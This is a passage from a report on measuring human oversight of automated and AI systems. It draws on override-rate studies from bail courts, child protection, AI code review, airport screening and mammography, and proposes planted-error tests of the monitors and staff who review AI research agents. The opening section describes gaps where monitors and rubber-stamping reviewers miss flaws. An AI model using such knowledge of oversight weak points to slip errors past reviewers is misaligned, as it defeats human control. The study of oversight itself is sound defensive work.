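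Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, want governments to ask for tests with planted errors at the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies use AI agents for much of their own research, and other AI systems monitor the agents and pass a small selection of cases to human staff. Testers have planted failures to see what the monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Staff at Anthropic manually review about 50 records of agent activity a week. One planted flaw a week would make up about 2% of that queue, and collecting 12 results would take 12 weeks.

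The proposed measure is the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the staff miss. On its own, this share could be low even when the staff are rubber-stamping, which it is meant to reveal. If the monitors identify 95% of the flaws, at most 5% can get past both, even if the staff approve everything they see. To measure human detection, testers would have to put some flaws directly into the staff's queue and report those results separately.

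## Override rates reported from deployed systems

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers with planted errors may instead compare its override rate with rates published for other systems. To interpret a published rate, it needs the number of decisions, the number of overrides and some idea of how often the system was wrong. Published figures often lack at least one of these.

Three low override rates from Europe are often cited in this debate. Polish job centres reportedly changed well under 1% of the profiles that a tool gave to unemployed people. Spanish police reportedly kept about 95% of the risk scores from their VioGén system, and Catalan prison staff reportedly changed about 3% of the scores from the RisCanvi tool. All three figures predate 2025 and are best treated as unconfirmed historical reports. They are also given without the number of decisions, which is needed to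 calculate a margin of error. A rate of 3% could come from 3 changes in 100 decisions, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, or from 3,000 in 100,000, with an interval from 2.9% to 3.1%.

American researchers have published fuller figures, many from bail hearings. Pretrial risk tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommend release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, describe a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendations followed them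 70% of the time.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that child protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, declined to investigate 34% of the cases that a risk tool had flagged for mandatory investigation.

| Recommendations | Decisions | Override rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, all | 37,855 | 18% | 17.6% to 18.4% |
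| Mid-Atlantic city, to release | about 31,800 | 12% | 11.6% to 12.4% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, to detain | about 6,100 | 54% | 53% to 55% |
| Public Safety Assessment trial | about 950 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| Allegheny County, flagged cases | about 930 | 34% | 31% to 37% |

The trial's count assumes that judges saw a recommendation in half the cases, and the Allegheny count comes from the researchers' later paper.

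Predictions about other judges are less precise because of the design effect. With about 610 cases per judge and an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the 37,855 bail decisions carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 16% and 20%. The true *ρ* may be quite different, but even the wider interval is narrow enough for most purposes.

The 18% override rate is much harder to interpret. The judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain but only about one in eight of the recommendations to release. Their overall rate was low mainly because the tool recommended release in 84% of cases. If it had recommended detention half the time and the judges had kept the same habits, their override rate would have been 33%.

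The reported override rate also depends on how a study defines an override. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who cannot pay bail as detained. If the tool recommended release and the judge set bail that the defendant couldn't afford, the case counts as an override, even if the judge expected the defendant to pay and go home.

The tool's error rate can't be read directly from these records. If the court releases a defendant who then misses a hearing, the recommendation to release was wrong in hindsight, but nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved. Validation studies offer a rough substitute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 for the area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy. This is the probability that the tool ranks a random person who goes on to misbehave above a random person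 who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. These tools make plenty of errors for a judge to catch, but the measure doesn't identify which recommendations were wrong.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the high override rates and the tools' small effects that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. But judges can override a tool often and still rely on it. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations may still approve many of the other 70% without much thought. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who makes a mistake takes less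 of the blame if the tool recommended the decision.

### The Allegheny natural experiment

Allegheny County's hotline takes calls about possible child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which cases to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One of its models estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of another call about the same child. The tool converts both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

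The county later discovered that database queries meant to count events in a family's history sometimes returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores as if part of that history didn't exist. The county fixed the fault and, unusually, was open about it. The researchers could then recalculate the score each worker should have seen and compare it with the one on the screen. The fault had in effect introduced errors into live work, and the researchers point out that a trial that deliberately gave child-protection staff wrong scores would be unethical.

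*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), an extended version of the study, gives the counts for 10,946 cases up to December 2017. It leaves out cases without a score and cases where the worker had no choice, such as when the law requires an investigation.

| | Tool showed a flag | Tool showed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct score called for a flag** | 891 | 1,958 |
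| **Correct score called for no flag** | 41 | 8,056 |

Most displayed scores were close to what the tool should have shown, but the flag differed from what it should have been in 18% of cases, nearly always because it was missing. Even a correctly displayed score could be a poor guide to a child's safety.

The workers investigated about 77% of the cases that called for a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a missing flag made little difference even where the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.

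The investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose cases the workers had closed, so the study has no count of the errors that workers missed in those cases.

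The workers did not ignore the tool, although a worker who ignored it completely would also have investigated at the same rate with and without a flag. After the county introduced the tool, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for cases that called for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest.

The tool's own scores may also have helped workers correct its errors. Fogliato and colleagues note that most families with a missing flag still had fairly high scores on the screen, so workers could see that something was worrying.

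The fault also didn't affect cases at random. When Fogliato and colleagues compared cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score was too low. If workers had only recognized the error, they would have investigated both groups equally often, so the underscored families were probably at greater risk. A query that wrongly returns zero changes a score only if the true count is above zero, so the fault probably affected families with longer histories. A tester who plants errors can avoid this problem by choosing the cases at random.

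The evidence from false flags is less reassuring, though it rests on very few cases. In the 2020 paper, workers declined to investigate 43% of falsely flagged cases, compared with 34% of all flagged cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that workers were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong. But if their sample contained about 41 false flags, like the later one, the interval around the 43% runs from just under 30% to just under 60%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 460 false flags and as many correct ones.

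The 2022 paper makes a different comparison and suggests the opposite. Falsely flagged families were more likely to be investigated than unflagged families with similar correct scores, though the p-value of 0.02 missed the researchers' 1% significance threshold. Their investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias in these findings. This result and the earlier one could both be true, because workers may discount a wrong flag somewhat and still be swayed by it.

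Even the override rate for flagged cases is less certain than its interval suggests. In the 2022 paper, which uses a somewhat different sample from the same period, workers declined to investigate only about 23% of correctly flagged cases. False flags are too rare to explain the difference from 34%. The choice of cases moved the rate by about ten points, compared with about three from sampling error.

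The study is still some of the best evidence against Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Green's survey covers policy documents about this tool, which he describes as notably controversial. The workers were better placed than many reviewers because they heard the call, could open the family's correct records, and had mostly learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether staff who started later would do as well.

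The researchers also wonder whether an explanation of each score would have helped. A worker who saw "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a thick file might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the zero and never opened the file. The workers compensated for many of the tool's errors, but there is no sign that they realised it was faulty. The physicians who classified heart sounds with an unreliable aid did much the same.

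An older natural experiment suggests that people catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. A single override rate would average over both kinds of error.

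### When judges override, do decisions improve?

Angelova and colleagues had no corrected score like the one the Allegheny researchers could check workers against, so they judged the bail overrides by what defendants went on to do. A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct among them, however poor the judge's choices are, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

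Some people in that hypothetical group were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The city assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 90% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. The researchers did this at many score thresholds to build a comparison for every judge.

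On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase from the mean, compared with letting the tool choose the same number of people to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version on the *Review of Economic Studies* website.

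These results depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. Without using the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got similar results with several ways of extending the line. The results also changed little when they redefined misconduct to cover only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences.

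A judge might also override for reasons other than the risk of misconduct, such as sympathy for a defendant's family, and look unskilled by this measure. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only that risk, so the measure fits bail decisions better than sentencing, where judges may also weigh punishment and deterrence.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An auditor with only the log could not have told a judge whose overrides prevented misconduct from one whose overrides increased it.

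The more accurate and less accurate judges differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors in the file, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges put greater weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the less accurate judges on demographic factors such as race.

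Even with about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues mostly could not identify which judges beat the tool, though they could estimate the share who did. An employer with a few dozen overrides per reviewer will know far less about the quality of each person's overrides.

The city stopped using this version of the tool, at least temporarily, in early 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews it depended on. The figures describe judges using a simple points-based score and may not apply to a newer AI system that explains its recommendation in fluent prose.

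### Conflicting evidence on overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, judges given the tool's recommendations made about as many errors as judges without them, both in releasing people who reoffended and in being too strict with people who didn't. In a separate analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. If that is right, many of the judges' overrides were probably improvements.

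A null result from 1,891 cases does not rule out a real effect. If each group had about 950 cases and 30% of defendants reoffended or missed court, the trial had 80% power only for differences of about six percentage points or more. Detecting an effect of 2.4 points, the size of the harm in the mid-Atlantic city, with the same power would take about 5,600 cases per group.

The studies also tested different tools, so they need not contradict each other. A judge whose overrides improve on a poor tool's decisions will make a good tool's decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a more sophisticated algorithm on bail data and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges' own decisions. If a court used a tool that good, the same overrides would do more harm. The value of reviewers' overrides is therefore likely to change when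 an organisation replaces its AI system with a better one, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

Research outside the courts is also divided on whether overrides improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who more often overrode a tool's recommendations made worse hires. They also cite research on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which many doctors who departed from treatment guidelines did no better than chance. But in a 2022 study, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit. Fogliato and colleagues point to shop managers who improved on an automatic ordering system by accounting for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the system left out.

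Useful overrides tend to draw on information the system lacked, but having that information doesn't guarantee a useful override. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They relied on a short report that listed most of the tool's inputs and a few further details, and only about one judge in ten made good use of those details. A reviewer in an approval queue who sees only the AI system's output is in a weaker position than either group.

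## Records broken down by reviewer, shift and workload

The override rates from courts and the child protection hotline are averages over many people and hours. If a log also records who made each decision and when, an analyst can check whether reviewers override less as they gain experience, as a shift wears on or as the queue grows. It is much harder to tell whether such a fall means weaker review.

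### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

AI coding agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person reviews before they are added to the software. The reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or only leave comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to test whether people become more lenient as they review more of these requests. Their sample was 11,429 reviews made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten requests. They split each person's record at its midpoint.

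Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later halves. Requests for changes, the nearest equivalent of an override, fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of the records to 5.6% in the last tenth. Averaging the tenths within each half gives a smaller fall, from about 8.9% to 6.7%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

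Hardly any of this would have been visible in one person's record. The median reviewer did 17 reviews, so a typical reviewer approved two or three requests in the first half and about three in the second. Detecting a rise in approval rate from 30.1% to 36.8% for one reviewer, with 80% power, would take about 780 reviews in each half.

The changes in individual approval rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For someone with eight or nine reviews in each half, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 23 points, so most of the differences between reviewers could be noise. Averaging over 400 reviewers reduces the margin of error twentyfold. The mean rise, counting each reviewer equally, was 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 9. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. A manager could conclude that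 the group had changed but could not identify the reviewers responsible.

Dividing the reviewers by coding agent brings the small-sample problem back.

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

When individual changes vary this much, it takes about 130 reviewers to detect an average rise of 6.1 points, and only Copilot had that many. The other three intervals include both zero and rises of eight points or more, so they are not evidence that those reviewers stayed as strict as before. The table also doesn't establish that Copilot's reviewers changed more than Devin's, because the interval for the 5.3-point gap between them runs from just below zero to about 11.

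### Better code or weaker review

Reviewers may have approved more because the code improved. All four agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Two simple explanations for the halving of change requests are that the error rate halved or that the detection rate halved. The table assumes that reviewers never ask for changes to correct code, and its starting error rate is invented.

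| | AI error rate (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Change-request rate | Errors missed per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 14% | 80% | 11.2% | 28 |
| Last reviews, if the code improved | 7% | 80% | 5.6% | 14 |
| Last reviews, if checking weakened | 14% | 40% | 5.6% | 84 |

Most of the researchers' checks do not rule out either explanation. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. So reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone, but better AI code would produce the same pattern. The agents' requests did not get shorter either, though length is a poor guide to the number of errors.

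A more informative check separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. An update reaches all of an agent's users at about the same time, so if better code explained the trend, approvals should follow the date. In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, approvals followed experience and hardly followed the date. However, experience and date rise together within each reviewer's record, and the median record contains about six approvals, well short of the old rule of thumb of ten events per variable.

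Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers check less after many good experiences. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on. Habituation is plausible, especially since Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in long sessions, but these records can't confirm it.

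The paper recommends rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing reviewers their own approval trend beside data on defects found later. The defect data would help most, because it supplies the missing measure of quality. An audit of long runs would eventually flag careful reviewers too.

### Why a long queue can weaken review

Pull requests waited a median of 3.9 hours for a review early in people's records and 13.5 hours later on, which may reflect a growing backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a mathematical reason why a backlog could weaken review even among conscientious people. In their model, the chance that an output is still wrong after *r* minutes of review is

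*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance that the output was wrong before review, *p*∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of review would catch, and *κ* measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review removes fewer errors than the one before and delays everything else in the queue. That delay affects more outputs when the queue is long, so a reviewer who wants to limit the combined harm from errors and delay will leave more outputs unchecked and spend less time on the rest.

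Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, review could in principle catch every error, and each minute catches 39% of those that remain (*κ* = 0.5). An error that gets through does as much harm as losing 100 minutes on a quiet day. After *r* minutes, further review prevents harm worth 5e^(−0.5*r*) quiet-day minutes per minute, and the reviewer should stop when that rate falls to the value of a minute. On a quiet day that value is 1, so the reviewer should stop after 3.2 minutes, having caught 80% of the errors. If congestion makes each minute four times as valuable, the reviewer should stop after 27 seconds, having caught 20%.

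These numbers are invented, and the paper's results come from mathematics, not from records of real reviewers. But if the mechanism is right, warning staff about automation bias would do little to prevent failures that depend on workload. The organisation would have to shorten the queue or make missed errors matter more to the reviewer.

### Airport officers under load

Airports have some of the best records for testing how time on task and workload affect detection, because their planted threats measure it directly. EU rules limit officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, on the assumption that attention fades. Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a 2016 field study by Meuter and Lacherez of sessions lasting up to 30 minutes. The officers' hit rate, the share of planted threats they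 reported, fell by two percentage points during a session, but only when they examined more than 5.4 images a minute.

The median was 5.4, so half the sessions were below that. Pooling all the sessions would have shown a fall of only about one point. The airport's system also did not record false alarms, so the officers may have become worse at seeing threats or only more reluctant to report them.

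Buser and her colleagues then ran a four-month field study in which 22 officers could screen for up to an hour. They examined about 250,000 X-ray images, including more than 6,000 planted threats. The hit rate again fell with time only when the load was high. But officers could stop when they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes, so the data from later minutes came disproportionately from officers who still felt alert. This could hide a decline.

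In the same study, differences between officers explained 9.9% of the variation in hits, while time on task, load, time of day and date together explained 1.8%. A comparison of workloads therefore has to account for which officers were working.

Buser's team also tested 71 officers in a laboratory and found the prevalence effect there too. The officers' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline over an hour, with or without breaks. Those who worked without breaks, however, reported more distress, which might affect their work in the long run.

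The largest study of shifts, *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* by Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, found no significant difference in detection between night, early-morning and standard morning shifts at a European airport. It used 1,437 officers' responses to 82,251 planted threats and almost four million ordinary bags. The officers caught 95% of the threats overall. Even if only 5,000 of the planted threats fell on night shifts and 25,000 on standard mornings, a simple comparison would have had 80% power to detect a difference of about one percentage point.

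The rate at which officers wrongly rejected bags (false alarms) averaged 14%. It was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early-morning shifts than on standard mornings. A manager with only the ordinary log would have seen this difference between shifts, but it had no detectable connection with missed threats.

### Clinical alerts and the wrong kind of workload

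The evidence from doctors' responses to software alerts is more mixed, and it depends heavily on how workload is defined. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed 112 clinicians in and around New York for three and a half years. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

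Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted about as many reminders as their colleagues. The estimate is precise enough to rule out more than a slight fall in acceptance. But patients per year is a poor measure of pressure, since someone who works five calm days a week can see more patients than someone who works two hectic ones. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure and information overload among the causes of alert fatigue.

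The number of alerts mattered far more. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any of them. Acceptance fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed its repeats 88% of the time.

Overload could explain this, but clinicians with more reminders per visit may also have had sicker patients, for whom standard advice is more often unsuitable. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, which removes only part of that difference. Nobody checked whether the dismissed alerts were useful. The study covers 1.6 million alerts but compares clinicians' average rates, so its evidence on why clinicians differ comes from only 112 people.

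Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so a heavier workload could not have lowered the rate noticeably. An approval queue with very few overrides has the same problem.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation in six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to establish whether habituation occurs, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to trial-recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

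### The CO-OPS trial found no gain from changing the order

The strongest evidence on fatigue comes from breast screening in England, and its main result is null. Two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch from the same clinic. If readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch, two readers working in the same order will both be at their weakest for the same women. If the second reader started from the other end, every woman would have at least one fresher reader.

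The CO-OPS trial tested this idea in 46 screening centres over a year, with about 1.2 million women. It randomised whether the second reader worked through each batch in the same order as the first reader or in reverse. Reversing the order did not increase the number of cancers detected. With about 600,000 women in each group and cancer found in just under 1% of them, a trial this size could detect a change of roughly one in 18 in the number of cancers found, before any allowance for clustering.

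The batches were short, with a median of 35 women, or about 40 minutes of reading, so the trial alone could not rule out fatigue in longer sessions. But many readers did several batches without stopping. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's time stamps to join these batches and follow 360 readers for up to 200 cases after a break.

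Cancer detection did not fall significantly over those 200 cases. The share of cancers caught also did not change significantly, even with the inclusion of 2,046 cancers that screening had missed and that were found within three years.

Readers, however, recalled fewer women for more tests as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case. A recall resembles an override because the reader departs from the usual answer, although these readers had no AI recommendation. Most of the lost recalls were false alarms, but a supervisor who saw only the recall rate drop by almost a third might well have ordered shorter sessions. The false override rate can also fall with time on task while detection holds steady, and that improvement would look like fatigue to someone who had only the override log.

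The null result does not rule out a modest decline in detection. The odds of finding a cancer were 0.998 times as high for every five further cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, that interval compounds to anything between an 11% fall and a 2% rise in the odds. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists found that detection fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The 5% fall is well inside the English interval, so the two studies are compatible.

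Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that mammogram readers in England and Norway became more reluctant to recall anyone as a session went on, but no worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In England this mainly reduced recalls based on weak suspicions, while in Norway it may also have led readers to miss a few cancers. They think the result is most likely to hold where people set their own pace, as these readers did, but they don't assume that it applies to other kinds of work.

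### The parole hearings and their order

Case order can create the appearance of fatigue where there is none. The best-known example is a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero just before the judges stopped to eat, then returned to about 65% after the break. Many readers took this as proof that hungry or tired judges refuse requests because that is easier.

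The study compares early cases with late ones, so the two groups need to be alike. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that they weren't. The parole boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and within a session prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. If judges heard all the represented prisoners first, the success rate would fall by about 20 percentage points during a session even if no judge got tired.

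A fall of 20 points is much smaller than a fall from 65% to almost nothing, and Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern survived when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Glöckner added that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who put off cases that look long as a break approaches will tend to fill the last slots with refusals. His simulations suggested that such planning could explain part of the drop. It is still unclear how much fatigue contributed, if at all, and more rulings from the same courtrooms would not settle this while cases are ordered the same way.

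In approval queues where reviewers choose their next case, their choices can also make overrides fall with time on shift. Someone who puts off complicated files until the next day will spend the last hour of the day approving simple ones.

The trial's design let Taylor-Phillips and colleagues test for this. In half the batches, one of the two readers saw the cases in reverse order, so the cases one reader saw last were the ones the other saw first. Recalls fell during the session in both orders, so the type of case cannot explain the fall. Fast readers with low recall rates might also have chosen longer sessions, so the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, and the pattern remained.

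### Night shifts that receive different cases

In the earlier example of a failing night shift, the AI system was wrong equally often day and night, so the lower override rate at night (1%, compared with 4% during the day) had to come from weaker review. But if the night shift receives easier cases, reviewers who are as good as the day staff can also have a 1% override rate.

| Night shift | AI error rate at night | Detection rate | Override rate | Errors approved in 2,000 decisions |
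|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 1% | 80 |
| Easier cases, same review | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 5 |
| Harder cases, weaker review | 20% | 20% | 4% | 320 |

The second row is a false alarm. The third row is worse, because night reviewers miss four errors in five while their override rate exactly matches the day shift's. Shift and case mix are confounded, meaning that they vary together, so the log cannot show which of them changed the override rate.

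Differences in case mix can easily matter this much. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, a study of 401,682 women and 192 readers in England, the first reader recalled 9.57% of women at their first screening and 3.90% at later ones. At those rates, a reader would recall about 4.5% of women if 10% of the list were first screenings, and about 6.2% if 40% were.

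Night queues differ from day queues for many ordinary reasons. Urgent cases can't wait until morning, customers in other time zones use different products, and a supervisor may hold back difficult files until senior staff arrive. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that at airports, business travellers with light bags fly early and families with full suitcases fly later.

### Designs that separate load from case mix

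An organisation can deal with confounding by changing how it assigns cases to reviewers, or by recording enough detail to compare similar cases. Each approach needs log fields besides the AI output, the reviewer's decision and a time stamp for each.

| Design | Extra log fields |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of cases | Case ID; arrival time; shift or position drawn at random; shift or position actually used; reason for any swap |
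| Comparison within the same reviewer | Coded reviewer ID; start and end of shift; breaks; decisions since the last break; version of the AI system |
| Adjustment for case type and AI confidence | Case type; urgency; AI confidence score as it stood at the time; version of the AI system; queue length |
| Planted errors balanced across shifts | Planted-case marker; ID, type and difficulty of the error; planned and actual shift; queue length; earlier uses of the same error |

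#### Random assignment

Software can randomly assign each case that is safe to delay to the day or night shift. On average, both shifts then receive equally difficult work and the same share of AI errors. Urgent cases must be excluded, so the result applies only to cases that can wait. To test the effect of workload within a shift, the organisation can randomise the order of cases, as CO-OPS did, or cap the queue on randomly chosen days.

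Reviewers sometimes swap cases, and rarely at random. If a night reviewer passes ten awkward files to the day team, an analyst who sorts decisions by the shift that handled them reintroduces the confounding. Comparing cases by the shift the software assigned avoids this, though it somewhat dilutes the difference. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues left out cases that readers had taken out of order, then checked that including them did not change their conclusions. They could do both because the trial's software had recorded the intended order.

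Random assignment balances the AI error rate across shifts, but a lower override rate on one shift could still mean fewer mistaken overrides, as with the mammogram readers' recalls. Comparing shifts therefore requires checking later which outputs were wrong, at least for a sample from each shift.

#### Comparison within the same reviewer

When the same people work both shifts, comparing each person's night shifts with their own day shifts removes the effect of personal habits. This matters a lot if people differ as much as the airport officers Buser studied.

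Yu and colleagues compared reviewers with themselves, but the cases may still differ in such a comparison. Their main uncertainty remained because the code could have changed between the early and late reviews. If everyone works days in March and nights in April, an update to the AI system at the end of March would look like an effect of night work. Having some people start with nights and others with days removes that problem.

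The log should also record actual shift times. Riz à Porta and colleagues could not get them from the airport, so they inferred each shift from an officer's first and last recorded activity and excluded shifts that looked too short or too long.

#### Adjustment for case type and AI confidence

If nobody can reassign cases, the analyst can compare override rates within each type of case and then average them, using the same mix of case types for both shifts. In the mammography example, the two lists that produced 4.5% and 6.2% would have identical rates after this adjustment. Riz à Porta and colleagues went further with their airport data, comparing officers on different shifts during the same hour of the day and adjusting for the season, the checkpoint and the number of bags passing through it. For example, an officer who started at 2 a.m. and one who started at 6 a.m. both examine bags from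 the same group of passengers at 8 a.m.

An AI system's confidence score may capture differences that case type misses. It is useful only if low confidence goes with more errors and the relationship is the same on both shifts. An update can change the meaning of a score, so the analyst should compare scores only within one version. The log must keep the score from the time of the review, because a newer version gives a different number.

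If tired reviewers miss more because they read faster, comparing only decisions that took equally long removes the effect the analyst is looking for. The analyst should adjust for things that differ before the review starts, such as case type, but not for consequences of workload, such as reading time. Adjustment also can't correct for anything missing from the log, such as a supervisor's hunch about which files to hold back.

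#### Planted errors balanced across shifts

Planted errors avoid most of the problem because the tester decides what each shift receives, but each shift must get an equally hard set. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy planted errors and 50% of hard ones. A day shift given eight easy and four hard errors would catch 77% on average, and a night shift given four easy and eight hard ones would catch 63%, although both review equally well. The tester should therefore group the errors by type and difficulty and divide each group between the shifts at random. To test the effect of workload as well, the software can release half the errors when the queue is long and half when it is short.

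The same error can appear on both shifts if different people see it. But errors become familiar if they are reused for too long. In four years of data from one airport, Buser found that the average hit rate on planted threats rose and officers' scores moved closer together. Ranking officers with a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication, took 92 planted images per officer in the first half-year and 205 in the last. Buser suggests replacing perhaps a tenth of the images every year.

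Those numbers are far higher than the four planted errors that can distinguish a skimmer from an attentive reviewer. Airport officers are trained and tested constantly, so nearly all of them catch most threats. Ranking people who are almost equally good takes many more trials than finding someone who hardly looks.

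## Second reviews, decision times and appeals

An organisation can estimate how many real mistakes its reviewers have let through by having someone else recheck a random sample of approved outputs. Planted errors don't provide this estimate, because they only show how reviewers respond to mistakes a tester inserted.

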